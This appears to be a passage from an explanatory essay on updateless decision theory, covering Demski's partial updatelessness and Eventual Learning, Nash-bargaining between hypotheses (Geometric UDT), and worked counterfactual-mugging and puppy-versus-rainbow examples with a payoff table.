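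This requires a standard for calling one prior better than another. Every coin toss lands either heads or tails, so a toss is "fair" only from somebody's point of view. Demski would call a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence that comes up heads about half the time and has no other pattern the agent could exploit. This test works for coins but not for worlds, which don't come in sequences, and Dai regards the contents of the right prior as an unsolved problem in philosophy. A commenter raised the more practical difficulty that another agent could punish those who revise their priors. Revising a prior is then one more way of acting on what one has learned, and it can do the agent as much harm as any other.

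### Updating late

The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes its aim more broadly as letting the weights change in some ways without fully updating on the evidence. An agent that does this is *partially updateless*. It might update on only some kinds of fact, as in the proposal to update only on calculations, or it might update on everything after a delay.

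Demski defines a principle of the second sort, called *Eventual Learning*. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₜ be what that prior would become after updating on everything the agent has observed up to time *t*. At time *t*, the agent follows the policy that is best by

$$P_{f(t)}$$

where *f*(*t*) usually lags behind *t* but grows without limit. If *f*(*t*) is always 0, the agent never updates, and if *f*(*t*) = *t*, it updates at once. Because *f* keeps growing, the agent eventually takes every observation into account.

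Suppose the delay is 100 weeks. In an ordinary mugging, the agent hasn't updated on the coin when Omega asks, so it pays. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every week and gets rich. If Omega keeps using a single toss that landed tails, the agent pays for about 100 weeks, loses $10,000, and then stops. 100 weeks after learning that it lives on Earth, the agent stops caring what the lizards think. These are close to the answers many people want.

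By the original prior, paying for 100 weeks is worth $495,000, and paying for 50 years is worth $12.87 million. Before the toss, the agent would give up as much as the difference, $12.375 million, to bind itself to keep paying, so the delay only postpones the conflict between its earlier and later selves. Omega could also wait two years after the toss before first asking for money, and the agent would refuse even that first request. No particular delay seems correct, because a short one gives up good bargains and a long one leaves the agent serving lizards for most of its life.

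Defenders of fixed weights will invoke the stability argument, that an agent which updates late has a reason to rewrite itself as one that never updates. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would leave itself alone either. One with a broad and foolish prior might well rewrite itself, since it could see the problem with lizards as clearly as we do. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic results of the kind that was missing, giving conditions under which several versions of updateless agent keep their own properties over time. This weakens Demski's earlier reply, but the results apply only to agents that meet those conditions.

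Updating only on some kinds of fact runs into the same difficulty. An agent could update on which planet it lives on but not on coin tosses. It would ignore the lizards, and it would pay Omega when the offer depended on a coin toss but not when it depended on the planet. Whichever facts an agent updates on, it can no longer coordinate with versions of itself that learned something different about them. Soto notes that there are indefinitely many ways to choose these facts, and that the choices don't form a single scale from more to less updateless.

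The agent could also leave its decision rule alone and choose a prior that limits how much the payoffs in one world can depend on conduct in others. Lizards would then have too little influence to matter. The objection is that the actual dependence could exceed the limit, so the agent would be deluding itself. Demski compares the limit to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no fatal traps. The assumption is false, but without it no agent could safely explore. This is a fair defence of a simplification in a theorem, but it gives an agent little reason to believe that lizard worlds are impossible.

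### A bargain between worlds

Under all these proposals, the agent adds up values across worlds, so a large enough gain in one world can justify any loss in another. One could instead treat the worlds as parties to a bargain in which each must get something. Demski credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

The *Nash bargaining solution* is a common rule for dividing gains. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. If one party gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain.

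In 2024, Demski tried this on repeated muggings that all depend on the same coin. The agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the fallback is $0 in both worlds.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
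| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best bargain is to pay twice and then refuse. This fits the feeling that the agent should give some weight to the heads world, but not so much that it keeps paying until it has nothing left.

The example proves less than it seems to, as Demski partly acknowledges by calling it a toy. Maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent that valued money logarithmically would also pay exactly twice. An agent that started with $10,000 would pay all five times under either description. The result also depends on the $0 fallback. After tails, an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $500, so $500 is the more natural fallback for the tails world. With that fallback, every payment leaves the tails world with less money than it would have without an agreement,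 so there is no deal.

The proposal in *Geometric UDT* adopts a fallback of this kind. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, and takes as the fallback π₀ whatever an updateful agent would do. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\prod_h \big(U_h(\pi)-U_h(\pi_0)\big)$$

where U_h(π) is how good the policy is expected to be if hypothesis *h* is true. Since two losses multiply to a positive number, the rule has to exclude any policy that leaves a hypothesis below its fallback, as a commenter noticed.

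In the nosy version of the puppy case, the fallback is to make what the evidence favours, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. More rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so any change that improves the result under one hypothesis worsens it under the other, and the machine keeps following the evidence. A trade between the hypotheses would be possible if each world were better at producing what the other hypothesis values. Suppose the rainbow world could produce either 100 worth of rainbows or 180 worth of puppies, and the puppy world either 90 worth of puppies or 200 worth of rainbows. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world would then double the value under both hypotheses.

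An updateless agent could still choose the resulting policy, but using different weights. In the puppy case, making what the evidence favours ties with always making rainbows when the weights are 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. Demski calls these weights a "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" 50-50 prior. An agent that bargains gives up some value as measured by its honest prior, here 5 points (95 instead of 100), to make sure that neither hypothesis ends up with nothing.

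If the heads and tails worlds are the two parties to the bargain, the agent refuses to pay Omega in the original mugging, because the tails world gets nothing in return for its $100. The agent does pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where both worlds pay $100 and receive $10,000, so each gains $9,900 over the fallback. Leong's arguments support the same choices. Someone who adopted updateless choice because it leads them to pay in the original mugging will think that bargaining has removed the result they wanted to keep.

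The result also depends heavily on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin in each of 2,600 weeks. If "these coins are fair" is a single hypothesis, always paying has an enormous expected gain under it. If every sequence of tosses is a separate hypothesis, one of them is the sequence of 2,600 tails. Always paying would lose $260,000 in that world, so that hypothesis can veto the policy, even though its weight is 1 in 2^2600. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the result depend less on how the prior is divided, but a hypothesis can still veto a policy however small its weight.

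Opposed hypotheses cause a similar deadlock. If puppies have positive value under one hypothesis and equally negative value under another, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product of gains can never rise above zero. The rule then gives the fallback the same score as a policy that does better under all the other hypotheses. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the fallback under all of them, and the agent is left with ordinary updating. Demski tentatively suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one. The agent would have to use its prior to choose the coalition, before it knew which hypothesis was true.
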